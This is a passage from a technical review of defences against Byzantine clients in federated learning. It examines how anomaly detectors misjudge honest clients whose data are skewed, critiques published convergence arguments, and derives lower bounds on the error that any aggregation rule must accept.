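| 0.25 | 0.811 | 64.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 30.6 |

Mahdavi and colleagues take the rise from 0.80 to 0.81 as a sign that Byzantine updates are easier to distinguish when honest ones vary more. A difference of 0.01 without error margins is weak evidence for this, especially as the model lost more than half its accuracy. They attribute that loss to the difficulty of learning from skewed data, which may be right, but they report no runs without attackers at these levels of skew.

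The reported precision of 0.80 is also ambiguous. In the usual sense, it means that a fifth of the excluded clients were honest. But Mahdavi and colleagues may have meant the share of accepted clients that were honest. Four fifths of all the clients were honest, so a server that excluded nobody would also score 0.80 on that measure. The score stayed between 0.798 and 0.801 when they quadrupled the threshold's sensitivity parameter or tripled the number of clients, as one would expect if the filter had very little effect.

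Sign flipping is a poor test of this detector because it changes only the signs of an update's mean and skewness. The update's length, the layers' shares and the share of coordinates near zero stay the same, so the server has little to detect unless the attackers also enlarge their updates.

### Honest clients that detectors misjudge

A run without attackers gives the clearest measure of false exclusion, because every exclusion is a mistake. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for seven existing detection methods and two versions of a new one, SafeFL. The CIFAR-10 test used 100 clients, each with about half of its images from one class. The table gives the share of honest clients excluded by some of these methods.

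| Method | How the server judges a client | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Clusters the updates | 43% | 39% |
| FLDetector | Predicts each client's model from earlier ones | 35% | 37% |
| FedREDefense | Tries to reproduce the update by genuine training | 22% | 9% |
| FLTrust | Compares the update with one from a root dataset | 18% | 11% |
| SafeFL-CL | Clusters the models' losses on synthetic data | 0% | 0% |

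FedREDefense's exclusion rate of 22 per cent is surprising, because it should accept any client that really trained. DeepSight, another of the seven existing methods, did better, excluding no clients on CIFAR-10 and 7 per cent on FEMNIST.

FLDetector excluded far fewer honest clients when some clients were malicious. With 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 clients malicious, it excluded about 5 per cent of the honest clients under one attack and none under another, compared with 35 per cent when every client was honest. A method that looks for outliers may exclude honest clients when there are no attackers that deviate more.

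Dou and colleagues seem to have swapped the columns for honest clients excluded and attackers missed, because their overall accuracies match these columns only if the two are switched. The 5 per cent above assumes that they did. Their results for SafeFL-ML, the second version of their method, also contradict its definition. SafeFL-ML excludes every client whose loss is above the median, which is about half of them, so its accuracy without attackers should be about 0.50, but they report 0.94.

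Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, compared five defences on iid data and on non-iid data, where each of 100 clients had only half the classes. The attackers planted backdoors by tampering with the training program. With FLTrust on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded on 1.7 per cent of triggered images with iid data and 28.3 per cent with non-iid data. In a second version of the attack, the rate rose from 5.3 to 26.5 per cent. With plain FedAvg, the rate in the first version also rose, from 25.9 to 38.5 per cent, so part of the increase with FLTrust may be because non-iid data makes the backdoor easier to plant.

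Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to the defences misclassifying honest updates as malicious. This is plausible, but they measured only accuracy and backdoor success, not how many honest clients the defences excluded. At least one of their figures looks wrong. They report that Krum reaches 88.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an untargeted attack, about 20 points above any other method.

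Their own system, Sentinel, avoids the problem by checking how each client trains instead of judging its update. Secure hardware on the client's device records how the training program runs and signs a report, and the server accepts the update only if the report shows no tampering. This check doesn't reject honest clients for having unusual data. In the experiments, the backdoor success rate was zero on both kinds of data, and training took between 9 and 20 per cent longer. But the attacks tested were exactly the kind of tampering that Sentinel looks for, and a client that collects wrongly labelled pictures and trains on them correctly could still pass.

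Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, used much more skewed data. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with $\alpha = 0.1$ and drew ten clients per round, two of them malicious in the attacked runs. Their server finds the main directions in which past global updates varied and stores them as the columns of a matrix $U$. It runs Krum on the new updates within this space and then removes any selected update $d$ for which the part outside the space,

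$$\rho(d) = \|d - UU^{\top}d\|$$

is too large. This is the distance between an input and its reconstruction by an optimally trained linear autoencoder, so SpectralKrum resembles the trained detectors, although it uses no neural network and no server-side data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all rounds.

| Attack | SpectralKrum | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 57.8 | 26.8 |
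| False labels | 39.0 | 57.1 | 27.3 |
| Sign flipping | 49.7 | 52.1 | 26.4 |
| Update shaped to fit the learned space | 49.7 | 39.6 | 26.4 |

When nobody attacked, SpectralKrum scored 13 points lower than the geometric median. One likely reason is that it bases its threshold on past global updates. Averaging cancels some of each client's peculiarities, so an honest client's update can easily lie further outside the learned space than any global update did. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives little help against false labels, because the resulting updates stay inside the space. In the table, it clearly beat the geometric median only against attackers who tried to fit the learned space and did so imperfectly.

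A defence that learns its policy by trial and error also did worse on skewed data. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 67.1 per cent with nearly even data ($\alpha = 5$) to 46.5 per cent with very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$). The attack's success rate rose from 44.2 to 61.1 per cent, though the results at $\alpha = 0.1$ varied by about 17 points.

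None of these four comparisons tested an autoencoder trained on normal updates. The high rates of false exclusion that Dou and colleagues measured therefore don't apply directly to the trained detectors, which are Li and colleagues' two, BRCA's, and later designs such as DVTG, FL-CLEANER and the activation-based autoencoder of Hallaji and colleagues. Huang's precision and recall figures for a single VAE on two-digit MNIST clients imply that it excluded between 1 and 6 per cent of honest clients, and FL-CLEANER excluded fewer than 1 per cent without an attack. These rates are much lower, but they come from easier datasets and from the people who designed or adapted the detectors.

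### Attack strength, number of clients and choice of metric

A simple model shows how the strength of an attack can hide the effect of skew. Suppose that each honest update is the sum of a common part $m$ and a part of length $b$ that comes from the client's own data and is perpendicular to $m$. More skew means a larger $b$. An honest update lies at distance $b$ from $m$. An attacker that multiplies its update by $-a$ lies further away, by a factor of

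$$\sqrt{a^2 + (1+a)^2\,\frac{\|m\|^2}{b^2}}$$

The table gives this factor for a plain sign flip ($a = 1$) and for Zhai and colleagues' flip ($a = 5$). The last column is for an attacker that adds noise that is five times as long as $m$ and perpendicular to the rest of its update.

| $b$ as a multiple of the length of $m$ | Flip with $a = 5$ | Flip with $a = 1$ | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 4.1 | 10.0 |
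| 1 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The strong flip stays at least five times as far from $m$ as an honest update, however skewed the data are. Skew could therefore appear hardly to matter in a test with the strong flip, but it would appear to ruin detection in a test with the plain flip. An attacker that copies an honest update has a factor of 1 at every level of skew. The early experiments correspond to the easier cases in this table because their clients sent whole sets of weights. The common part therefore included the entire current model and was probably much larger than anything one client's data could add.

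In this model, skew never makes an attacker easier to find, so a real improvement in detection must have another cause. *Poison to Detect* (2025) describes one in a different setting, where clients check whether a dishonest server is making their models overfit. Skewed data strengthen this overfitting, but they also make the clients' models drift apart, which makes the overfitting harder to detect. Which effect was stronger varied between tests. One backdoor-based check worked better on more skewed data, but its F1 score fell to 0.20 at $\alpha = 0.1$ when the server targeted several clients at once.

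The harm from excluding an honest client depends partly on the number of clients. In Zhai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, each client holds a different class, so if the server keeps excluding one honest client, the model loses a whole class and up to ten points of accuracy. In their MNIST test, 100 clients hold one digit each, with ten clients per digit, so the same mistake removes only a tenth of one digit's images. A detector could therefore exclude more honest clients in the MNIST test than in the CIFAR-10 test and still produce a better model.

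Some metrics can stay the same or improve while detection gets worse. Suppose ten of 50 clients are attackers. A server that excludes eight attackers and two honest clients has a precision of 0.80. If skewed data then raise its threshold so that it excludes only four attackers and one honest client, its precision is still 0.80, but it misses six attackers instead of two. Overall detection accuracy can also mislead. If 20 of 100 clients are attackers, a server that excludes all of them and 20 honest clients classifies 80 per cent of the clients correctly, and so does a server that excludes nobody.

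## What the detector papers argue about convergence

Experiments cover only the attacks that someone thought to try, whereas a Byzantine client may send anything. Li and colleagues therefore also make claims about convergence, but their arguments don't prove that the detectors work. In 2019 they argued that credit scores only change the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. In 2020 they argued that a server which removes malicious clients is simply running FedAvg. That year they also gave a theorem on linear regression and inferred from it that an attacker must be either harmless or easy to spot.

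### Weights that sum to one

In the 2019 design, the server averages client updates using credit scores instead of FedAvg's weights. Li and colleagues point out that these scores sum to one and argue that the new weighting "essentially scales down the learning rate", so they conclude that training converges whenever FedAvg does.

Two honest clients are enough to refute this. Let the model be a single number $x$, and let the clients have equal amounts of data and the losses

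$$\frac{(x-1)^2}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(x+1)^2}{2}$$

The gradients are $x-1$ and $x+1$. With equal weights their average is $x$, so training ends at 0. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the average is

$$0.9(x-1) + 0.1(x+1) = x - 0.8$$

and training ends at 0.8. The learning rate affects how quickly $x$ gets there, but no learning rate moves the end point from 0 to 0.8. The clients' average loss is 0.5 at the first point and 0.82 at the second.

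The 2019 formula gives exactly these weights, with the usual $L = 2$, if the autoencoder reconstructs the first client's update perfectly and the second's with an error of 2. The anomaly scores are then 1 and 3, so the second client gets a ninth of the first one's weight.

The weights sum to one, which counts against the claim. Scaling the learning rate by a factor $c$ would multiply every FedAvg weight by $c$, so the weights would sum to $c$. If they sum to one, $c$ is one and the learning rate has not changed. In the hard version of the 2019 rule, the weights do sum to less than one, because Li and colleagues define them as zero for excluded clients and $n_k/n$ for the rest. But their formula averages whole models, so excluding clients with 30 per cent of the data would shrink every parameter of the shared model by roughly 30 per cent in each round. They presumably rescaled the weights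 in their experiments, since the accuracy was close to FedAvg's.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, prove the general result. Suppose the server should minimize $\sum_k p_k F_k$, where $F_k$ is client $k$'s loss and $p_k$ its share of the data, but uses the weights $w_k$ instead. Under standard assumptions, training then approaches a point where the gradient of $\sum_k w_k F_k$ is zero. Measured by the squared gradient of the correct loss, the error that remains however long training lasts is at most

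$$2\kappa^2 \sum_k \frac{(p_k - w_k)^2}{w_k}$$

where $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ, much as $\zeta^2$ does. In the example with two clients, the sum is 1.78 and $\kappa^2$ is 0.36 for these weights, so the limit is 1.28. The actual squared gradient at 0.8 is 0.64. If an honest client's weight is zero, the sum is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. A hard threshold gives exactly that weight to every client it excludes.

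Credit scores change from round to round, so they do lasting harm only if they consistently give the same clients more weight. An honest client with unusual data is likely to have a high reconstruction error, and therefore a low score, in most rounds. If the two clients instead swapped weights after every round and the steps were small, $x$ would settle near 0.

FedAvg can have the same problem without any detector. Wang and colleagues show that it gives too much influence to clients that take more training steps. In the 2019 experiments, a client with 320 images took 400 steps per round and one with 160 images took 200. FedAvg gives the first client twice the weight because it has twice the data, and the extra steps roughly double its influence again. Correcting for this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.7 to 66.3 per cent in a test with 16 clients that had very uneven data and each made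 two passes over it. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) cautions that the size of the effect depends on the dataset and the model. The credit scores may therefore do little harm in many applications, but this would need to be tested.

The 2019 argument also assumes that FedAvg converges. FedAvg isn't guaranteed to converge when a client is Byzantine, which is why a detector is needed.

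### Exclusion and the convergence of FedAvg

Li and colleagues (2020) write that their method "shares the same convergence property" as FedAvg because it differs only in excluding some malicious clients. They cite two papers for this property. McMahan and colleagues' original FedAvg paper has no convergence theorem, so the claim rests on *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019), by a different group, Li, Yang and colleagues.

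That paper proves that the gap between FedAvg's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of training steps each client takes. The proof requires every client's loss to be smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), the gradients to be limited in size, and the learning rate to fall over time. It also assumes that either all clients take part or the server draws them at random.

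A linear classifier like the one in the 2020 MNIST test can meet the convexity condition if its loss includes a penalty on large weights, but the convolutional and recurrent networks in the other two tests do not meet it. The falling learning rate also matters, because Li, Yang and colleagues give an example in which FedAvg with a fixed rate $\eta$ and $E$ steps per round ends up at a distance of order $\eta(E-1)$ from the best model.

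Within these limits, the 2020 claim is right if detection is perfect. The server draws clients at random, so removing every attacker and nobody else leaves a random sample of honest clients. Losing some honest clients at random would also matter little when $E$ is large. In the theorem, drawing 50 clients instead of 100 raises one term from $0.04E^2G^2$ to $0.08E^2G^2$, where $G^2$ is the limit on the expected squared gradient, but the bound already contains the term $8(E-1)^2G^2$.

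A detector, however, chooses whom to exclude by looking at what they send. Suppose that 90 honest clients have the loss $(x-1)^2/2$ and ten have the loss $(x+1)^2/2$, so the best model is 0.8. If the server drops half of the clients at random, the average still points towards 0.8 over many rounds. If it accepts 95 per cent of updates from the large group but only half of those from the small one, about 85.5 and 5 clients remain, and training ends near

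$$\frac{85.5 - 5}{90.5} \approx 0.89$$

If it always excludes the small group, training ends at 1. In all three cases the server has run FedAvg on honest clients only.

Cho and Wang (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, analyse convergence without the unbiased participation that earlier proofs assume. They find that favouring clients with high losses speeds up training but can bias the result. According to *Stochastic Client Selection for Federated Learning with Volatile Clients* (2020), their theorem shows that biased selection can add a non-vanishing constant to the error. A detector that drops clients with unusual data probably favours those with low losses, so it could bias the model without speeding up training.

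Excluding clients based on what they send can cause bias even when all clients draw data from the same distribution. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) consider honest values that are never below 1 and have the density $3x^{-4}$. The mean is 1.5 but the median is only about 1.26, because a few values are very large. If a detector dropped every value above 3, it would exclude fewer than 4 per cent of honest clients, but the average of the rest would be 1.38. Adding more clients would not correct this, since the detector would keep removing the same part of the distribution.

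### The theorem on linear regression

The 2020 theorem concerns a model that predicts $\hat{y} = \langle w, x\rangle$, the sum of the inputs $x$ multiplied by the weights $w$, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$. Malicious clients add noise $\psi$ to their normal updates, and $f_a$ is their share of the total weight in the average. If $w_k^{t+1}$ is client $k$'s model after the next step without an attack and $\hat{w}_k^{t+1}$ is its model with one, then

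$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{w}_k^{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}[w_k^{t+1}] = f_a\Big(\mathbb{E}[\psi] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta \sum_{i=1}^{B} \langle \psi, x_{k,i}\rangle\, x_{k,i}\Big]\Big)$$

where $B$ is the number of examples in the step.

Li and colleagues omit the proof for lack of space, but it is short. The attack moves the shared model from $w$ to $w + f_a\psi$. The gradient on an example $(x, y)$ changes from $(\langle w, x\rangle - y)\,x$ to

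$$(\langle w, x\rangle - y)\,x + f_a\langle \psi, x\rangle\, x$$

so a client that takes one step from the shifted model ends up $f_a\psi - \eta f_a \sum_i \langle\psi, x_i\rangle x_i$ away from where it would have been. Taking expectations gives the theorem.

The theorem is correct, but it covers a single step and contains no detector, reconstruction error or threshold. It shows that excluding attackers removes their effect, which is true of any method that excludes them.

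It also measures only the average shift, which can be zero when the attack does harm. If the noise is independent of the data and has mean zero, then $\mathbb{E}[\psi] = 0$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[\langle \psi, x\rangle x] = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] = 0$$

The right-hand side of the theorem is therefore zero, no matter how large the noise is or how many clients send it. But in the experiments that Li and colleagues present as confirming the theorem, random noise made a simple classifier less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grew as the attackers' share rose towards 50 per cent.

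The harm comes from the spread of the noise. Suppose the model is a single number, already at its best value with a loss of 0, and every input is 1. The attackers hold 30 per cent of the weight. If they all add the same number, either 10 or −10 with equal probability, the shared model moves up or down by 3. The average shift is zero, but the loss rises to $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3^2 = 4.5$ every time.

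Sign flipping shifts the average of the clients' models. It amounts to adding $\psi = -2w$, so if half the clients flip otherwise identical models, the shared model becomes $w - w = 0$. This may help explain why flipping did more damage than random noise in the same experiments.

### Harmless or conspicuous

Li and colleagues use the theorem to argue that attackers must choose between small changes, which do little harm, and large ones, which expose them. The claim about small changes holds for one round, but training takes many rounds.

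The theorem's own formula shows what can happen when an attack continues. Keep the model with one number and inputs of 1, let $\eta B = 0.1$ and let attackers with 30 per cent of the weight add $\psi = 1$ in every round. Each round adds 0.3 to the error, and the honest training step then removes a tenth of the total:

$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,(e_t + 0.3)$$

The error is 0.27 after one round, 0.51 after two and 1.76 after ten, and it levels off at 2.7. The attackers eventually cause ten times the error that the theorem predicts for a single step, although they never send a larger change than in the first round.

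A small, consistent bias in a client's messages can hide in the random variation of honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that an error can then remain however long training runs, if the server uses only clients' messages and does not track individual clients across rounds. The proof does not cover a detector trained on server-side data, because that detector has additional information. But the detectors of 2019 and 2020 also evaluate each round separately, so they cannot detect that a client's small deviations always point the same way.

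Looking at a client's history can help when honest differences are random. A bias a tenth as large as the noise in one update is practically invisible in one round. Over 400 rounds, the average noise falls to a twentieth of its original size, so the bias is twice as large as the noise. This works less well with non-iid data, since an honest client whose data contains only the digits 3 and 8 also deviates in much the same way every round.

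The claim that a large change exposes the attacker assumes that the reconstruction error rises with the harm done. It may not, because an autoencoder can reconstruct an enlarged honest update well, and surrogate vectors leave out most of the model. A large change also stands out less when honest clients differ a lot.

The backdoor attackers in the 2020 experiments don't fit clearly into either category. Li and colleagues say that these clients changed their updates only slightly, but enough for the backdoor to survive averaging. The detector still found most of them, but their attack was both small and harmful, which the argument from the theorem rules out.

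### A conditional guarantee

A correct theorem would have to account for both the honest clients that the detector excludes and the malicious ones it accepts. The following bound does so for one round in which accepted clients have equal weight.

Let $\bar g$ be the average of all honest clients' gradients, and let $\zeta^2$ be their mean squared distance from it. The server wrongly excludes a fraction $\alpha$ of the honest clients. Malicious updates make up a share $\lambda$ of those it accepts, and each lies within a distance $R$ of $\bar g$. The server's average is then off by at most

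$$(1-\lambda)\,\zeta\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} + \lambda R$$

To derive the first term, let $a$ be the distance between $\bar g$ and the average of the accepted honest clients. The honest clients' deviations from $\bar g$ sum to zero, so the average of the excluded ones must lie on the opposite side, at a distance of $a(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. A group's mean squared distance from a point is at least the squared distance of the group's average from that point. Therefore

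$$\zeta^2 \ge (1-\alpha)\,a^2 + \alpha\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)\,a}{\alpha}\right)^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,a^2$$

and so $a \le \zeta\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. Honest clients make up a share $1-\lambda$ of the server's average and contribute at most $(1-\lambda)a$ to the error. The malicious ones contribute at most $\lambda R$.

The table applies the bound to a round with 80 honest and 20 malicious clients.

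| Honest clients excluded | Attackers accepted | $R$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | $2\zeta$ | $0.10\,\zeta$ |
| 16 | 0 | – | $0.50\,\zeta$ |
| 16 | 4 | $2\zeta$ | $0.59\,\zeta$ |
| 16 | 4 | $50\zeta$ | $3.41\,\zeta$ |
| 40 | 0 | – | $1.00\,\zeta$ |

If attackers must stay close to the honest average, excluding 16 honest clients can do more harm than accepting four malicious ones. If they can move far from it, meaning $R$ is large, accepting them does more harm. A server therefore needs some idea of $R$ to choose a sensible threshold.

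The first term is the worst case, which occurs when the excluded clients all differ from the rest in the same way. In the earlier example of ten honest clients, eight sending 0 and two sending 1, $\zeta$ is 0.4. Excluding the two shifts the average by 0.2, which matches the formula exactly. If clients are excluded at random, the typical error (the root mean square) is smaller than the worst case by a factor of $\sqrt{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of honest clients. This factor is about 9 for the 80 clients in the table.

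A bound on each round leads to a bound on training. Suppose that clients send exact gradients and the server takes one step per round. Let the average loss $f$ be smooth, with a gradient that changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and let the learning rate $\eta$ be at most $1/L$. If the server's average is never off by more than $b$, each step satisfies

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\,b^2$$

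Adding up $T$ steps shows that the average squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{2\,(f(x_0) - f^*)}{\eta T} + b^2$$

where $f^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The first part vanishes as training continues and the second stays. For the fourth row of the table, $b^2$ is about $0.35\zeta^2$. In the example with two clients, excluding one of them gives $\alpha = 1/2$, $\zeta = 1$ and $b = 1$. Training then ends at 1 or −1, where the squared gradient is exactly 1.

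Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar result for noisy gradients and robust aggregation rules whose error is suitably bounded. Applying such a result to the detectors would take more work, because clients in the detector papers make many training steps before sending an update. The bound would have to use the spread of these updates, which can be much larger than the spread of the gradients.

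### What nobody has proved about the detectors

An assumption about the number of attackers is enough to limit $\lambda$. If a fifth of all clients are malicious and the server excludes a fifth of the honest ones, attackers make up at most 24 per cent of the accepted clients, even if the detector misses them all. Limits on $R$ and $\alpha$ would have to come from the detector's own properties.

A low reconstruction error does not limit $R$. If the autoencoder rebuilds an update $u$ as $\tilde u$, then

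$$\|u - \bar g\| \le \|u - \tilde u\| + \|\tilde u - \bar g\|$$

The reconstruction error controls only the first distance on the right-hand side. The second distance depends on what the decoder can produce, and it is unbounded for the linear autoencoders in Bouman and Heskes' proof. When the detector uses a surrogate vector, even the first distance is known only for the sampled coordinates.

Some autoencoders are less prone to this. Bouman and Heskes found that sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large positive or negative inputs, prevented the unlimited extrapolation they saw with other units, but they still found regions of low error between groups of normal data. An upper limit on the decoder's outputs would make $R$ finite, but $R$ could still be far too large to be useful. The server could also limit the length of every update directly, as FLTrust does in the method its theorem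 covers, but then the autoencoder would play no part in limiting $R$.

Even an ideal detector would leave $R$ large when clients' data differ. Yamaç and colleagues describe an ideal network that reproduces every normal input and maps any other input to the nearest normal one. An update with zero reconstruction error would then be identical to some normal update. But among 100 honest clients, one can lie almost $10\zeta$ from the average and still be within the heterogeneity limit. Attackers who copied that client's update would also have zero reconstruction error, and four of them among 84 accepted clients could add nearly $0.5\zeta$ to the error of the average.

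The difficulty with $\alpha$ is that low error in training does not guarantee low error on honest clients whose data differ from the training examples. The 2020 mean threshold adds to this problem because it can exclude as many as 99 of 100 honest clients, for example when 99 have an error of 1 and one has an error of 0.

A different threshold could limit $\alpha$ under a strong assumption. Suppose the server sets aside 99 honest updates, does not train the autoencoder on them, and excludes a client only if its reconstruction error is higher than all of theirs. If each new honest update is drawn independently from the same distribution as those 99, the chance of excluding it is at most 1 in 100. This assumption is hard to defend on non-iid data, because the stored updates may come from other clients and from earlier rounds, when the model was different. A low average exclusion rate also may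 not protect minorities. If the excluded 1 per cent are always the clients with the most unusual data, the error can still reach $0.1\zeta$ in every round.

Li and colleagues end the 2020 paper by naming "more analytical results" as future work. A useful result would be limits on $\alpha$ and $R$, derived from a stated assumption about how the honest clients' data may differ from the server's.

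## Why differing client data limits any guarantee

Limits on $\alpha$ and $R$ are hard to derive because an unusual update may come from either an attacker or an honest client with rare data. The server should drop the attacker's update and keep the honest client's, but no method can always tell them apart using only what the clients send. The resulting error remains however long training lasts.

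### One odd client among ten

Let the model be a single number $x$. Nine clients have the loss $x^2/2$, and the tenth has, or claims to have, the loss $(x-c)^2/2$ for some positive $c$. If the tenth client is honest, the average loss is lowest at $c/10$. If it is Byzantine, only the other nine count and the right answer is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must return the same number $\hat{x}$. Since

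$$|\hat{x} - 0| + |\hat{x} - c/10| \ge c/10,$$

it is wrong by at least $c/20$ in one of the cases.

A detector that either keeps or excludes the tenth client ends at $c/10$ or 0, so a wrong decision gives an error of $c/10$, twice the minimum. The server could reach the minimum by giving the tenth client a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, which leads to $c/20$ and an error of $c/20$ in both cases. Graded weights, like the credit scores of 2019, therefore have an advantage over hard exclusion in the worst case, although the 2019 formula isn't designed to produce this weight. Records of earlier rounds don't help, because a Byzantine client can answer every request with the gradient $x-c$, exactly as an honest client would.

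Karimireddy and colleagues use the same pair of cases to prove a limit for every algorithm. If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients may be Byzantine and the heterogeneity may be as high as $\zeta^2$, there are honest losses with average $f$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|^2 \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}$$

(For the loss itself, the same argument gives an error of $\delta\zeta^2/(8\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the curvature. The constant printed in the proof is twice as large, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

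The size of the limit follows from how unusual an honest client can be. A small group containing a share $\delta$ of the clients can be about $\zeta/\sqrt{\delta}$ away from the rest without exceeding the heterogeneity bound. Including or excluding the group moves the average by $\delta$ times that distance, or $\sqrt{\delta}\,\zeta$, whose square is $\delta\zeta^2$. In the example with ten clients, the proof sets $\zeta^2$ at $0.1c^2$, slightly above the actual heterogeneity of $0.09c^2$. The limit is then $c^2/400$, which is the squared gradient at a distance of $c/20$ from the right answer.

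The limit doesn't depend on how many gradients the clients compute, so longer training and larger batches don't lower it. It also applies when nobody attacks, because one of the two cases in the proof has no Byzantine clients.

### Copying an honest client

The tenth client in the example may be pretending to hold data that no honest client has. An attacker can also copy an honest client, as in the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, where all Byzantine clients send whatever one chosen honest client sends. The researchers tested this attack on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent. Centred clipping starts from a guess of the average and limits how far each update can move it. With bucketing, the server averages the updates in random pairs before aggregating them.

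| Aggregation rule | iid | Non-iid | Non-iid with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

A detector that scores updates one by one gives identical updates identical scores, whatever data it trained on, so it must keep both the copy and the original or exclude both. A server could look for duplicates instead, since sampling noise makes it very unlikely that two honest clients send exactly the same update. FedIDM does something similar by keeping only one update from each group of similar ones. But attackers can add a little noise to their copies, and a filter that matches loosely enough to catch these may also remove honest clients whose data are alike.

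Copying can do only limited harm, as the first row of the table shows. Suppose the 20 honest clients hold one digit each, with two clients per digit. Five copies of one client raise that digit's share of the average from 10 to 28 per cent and lower every other digit's share from 10 to 8 per cent, but the model still learns all ten digits. In general, the copies move the average by $\delta$ times the distance between the copied client and the honest average. This shift is $0.2\zeta$ if the copied client lies at distance $\zeta$, and $0.87\zeta$ for the most unusual client that the heterogeneity limit allows among 20.

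The large losses in the table come from how the defences respond to the copies. Krum and the medians estimate a typical update, and the five copies make one client look typical. A detector that excludes every client with an above-average error has a similar weakness. If 20 honest clients have errors spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the mean is 1 and the server excludes ten of them. If five attackers copy the client with the lowest error, the mean falls to 0.9, and the server excludes twelve honest clients and none of the attackers.

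### Breakdown below one half

The limit $\delta\zeta^2$ depends on heterogeneity having a fixed upper bound, which may not exist. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Two clients fit a line through the origin with slope $\theta$. One client holds the point (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), so their gradients are $\theta$ and 0. The mean squared distance from the average gradient is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without bound as $\theta$ moves away from 0.

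Allouah and colleagues therefore use a weaker assumption, called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. If $H$ is the set of honest clients, $f_i$ the loss of client $i$ and $f$ the average honest loss, it requires that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \quad \text{for all } x$$

The constant $G$ limits the differences that remain where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ lets the differences grow with the average gradient. The two clients above satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$. Setting $B=0$ recovers the fixed ceiling, with $G^2$ in place of $\zeta^2$.

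Let $q$ of the $n$ clients be Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

$$\frac{q}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Below this breakdown point, the loss can still exceed its minimum by

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{q}{n-(2+B^2)\,q}$$

The table gives the last fraction for 100 clients.

| Byzantine clients | $B=0$ | $B=1$ | $B=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
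| 16 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 4.0 |
| 17 | 0.26 | 0.35 | no guarantee |
| 33 | 0.97 | 33 | no guarantee |
| 34 | 1.06 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With $B=2$, one more attacker after the sixteenth is enough to rule out any guarantee, even though 83 of the 100 clients are honest.

The proof shows how a small minority can decide the outcome. Suppose two of ten clients are Byzantine. One pair has the loss $(x-z)^2/2$, another pair has $x^2/2$, and the remaining six have the nearly flat loss $sx^2/2$, where $s$ is small. The server can't tell which pair is Byzantine. If it is the pair with loss $x^2/2$, the best model for the honest clients is $z/(1+3s)$, which is almost $z$ because the six nearly flat losses have little effect. If it is the pair with loss $(x-z)^2/2$, the best model is 0.

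For $B^2=3$, the breakdown point is $1/5$, exactly the share of Byzantine clients here. With $G=1$, the dissimilarity condition allows $z$ to be about 16 when $s=0.01$ and about 163 when $s=0.0001$. Making $s$ smaller can therefore move the two possible answers arbitrarily far apart without changing $G$ or $B$.

Under label skew, the breakdown point has a simple interpretation. Suppose that the model still has something to learn from only a share $p$ of the honest clients, for example those that hold a rare digit. If these clients all have the gradient $g$ and the others have zero, the average is $pg$ and the mean squared distance from it is $p(1-p)\|g\|^2$. With $G=0$, this requires

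$$B^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

and the condition $q/n < 1/(2+B^2)$ becomes $q < p\,(n-q)$. The honest clients with the rare digit must outnumber the attackers. If 1,000 clients include only three with a certain class, three attackers are enough to put that class beyond any guarantee that rests on client messages alone.

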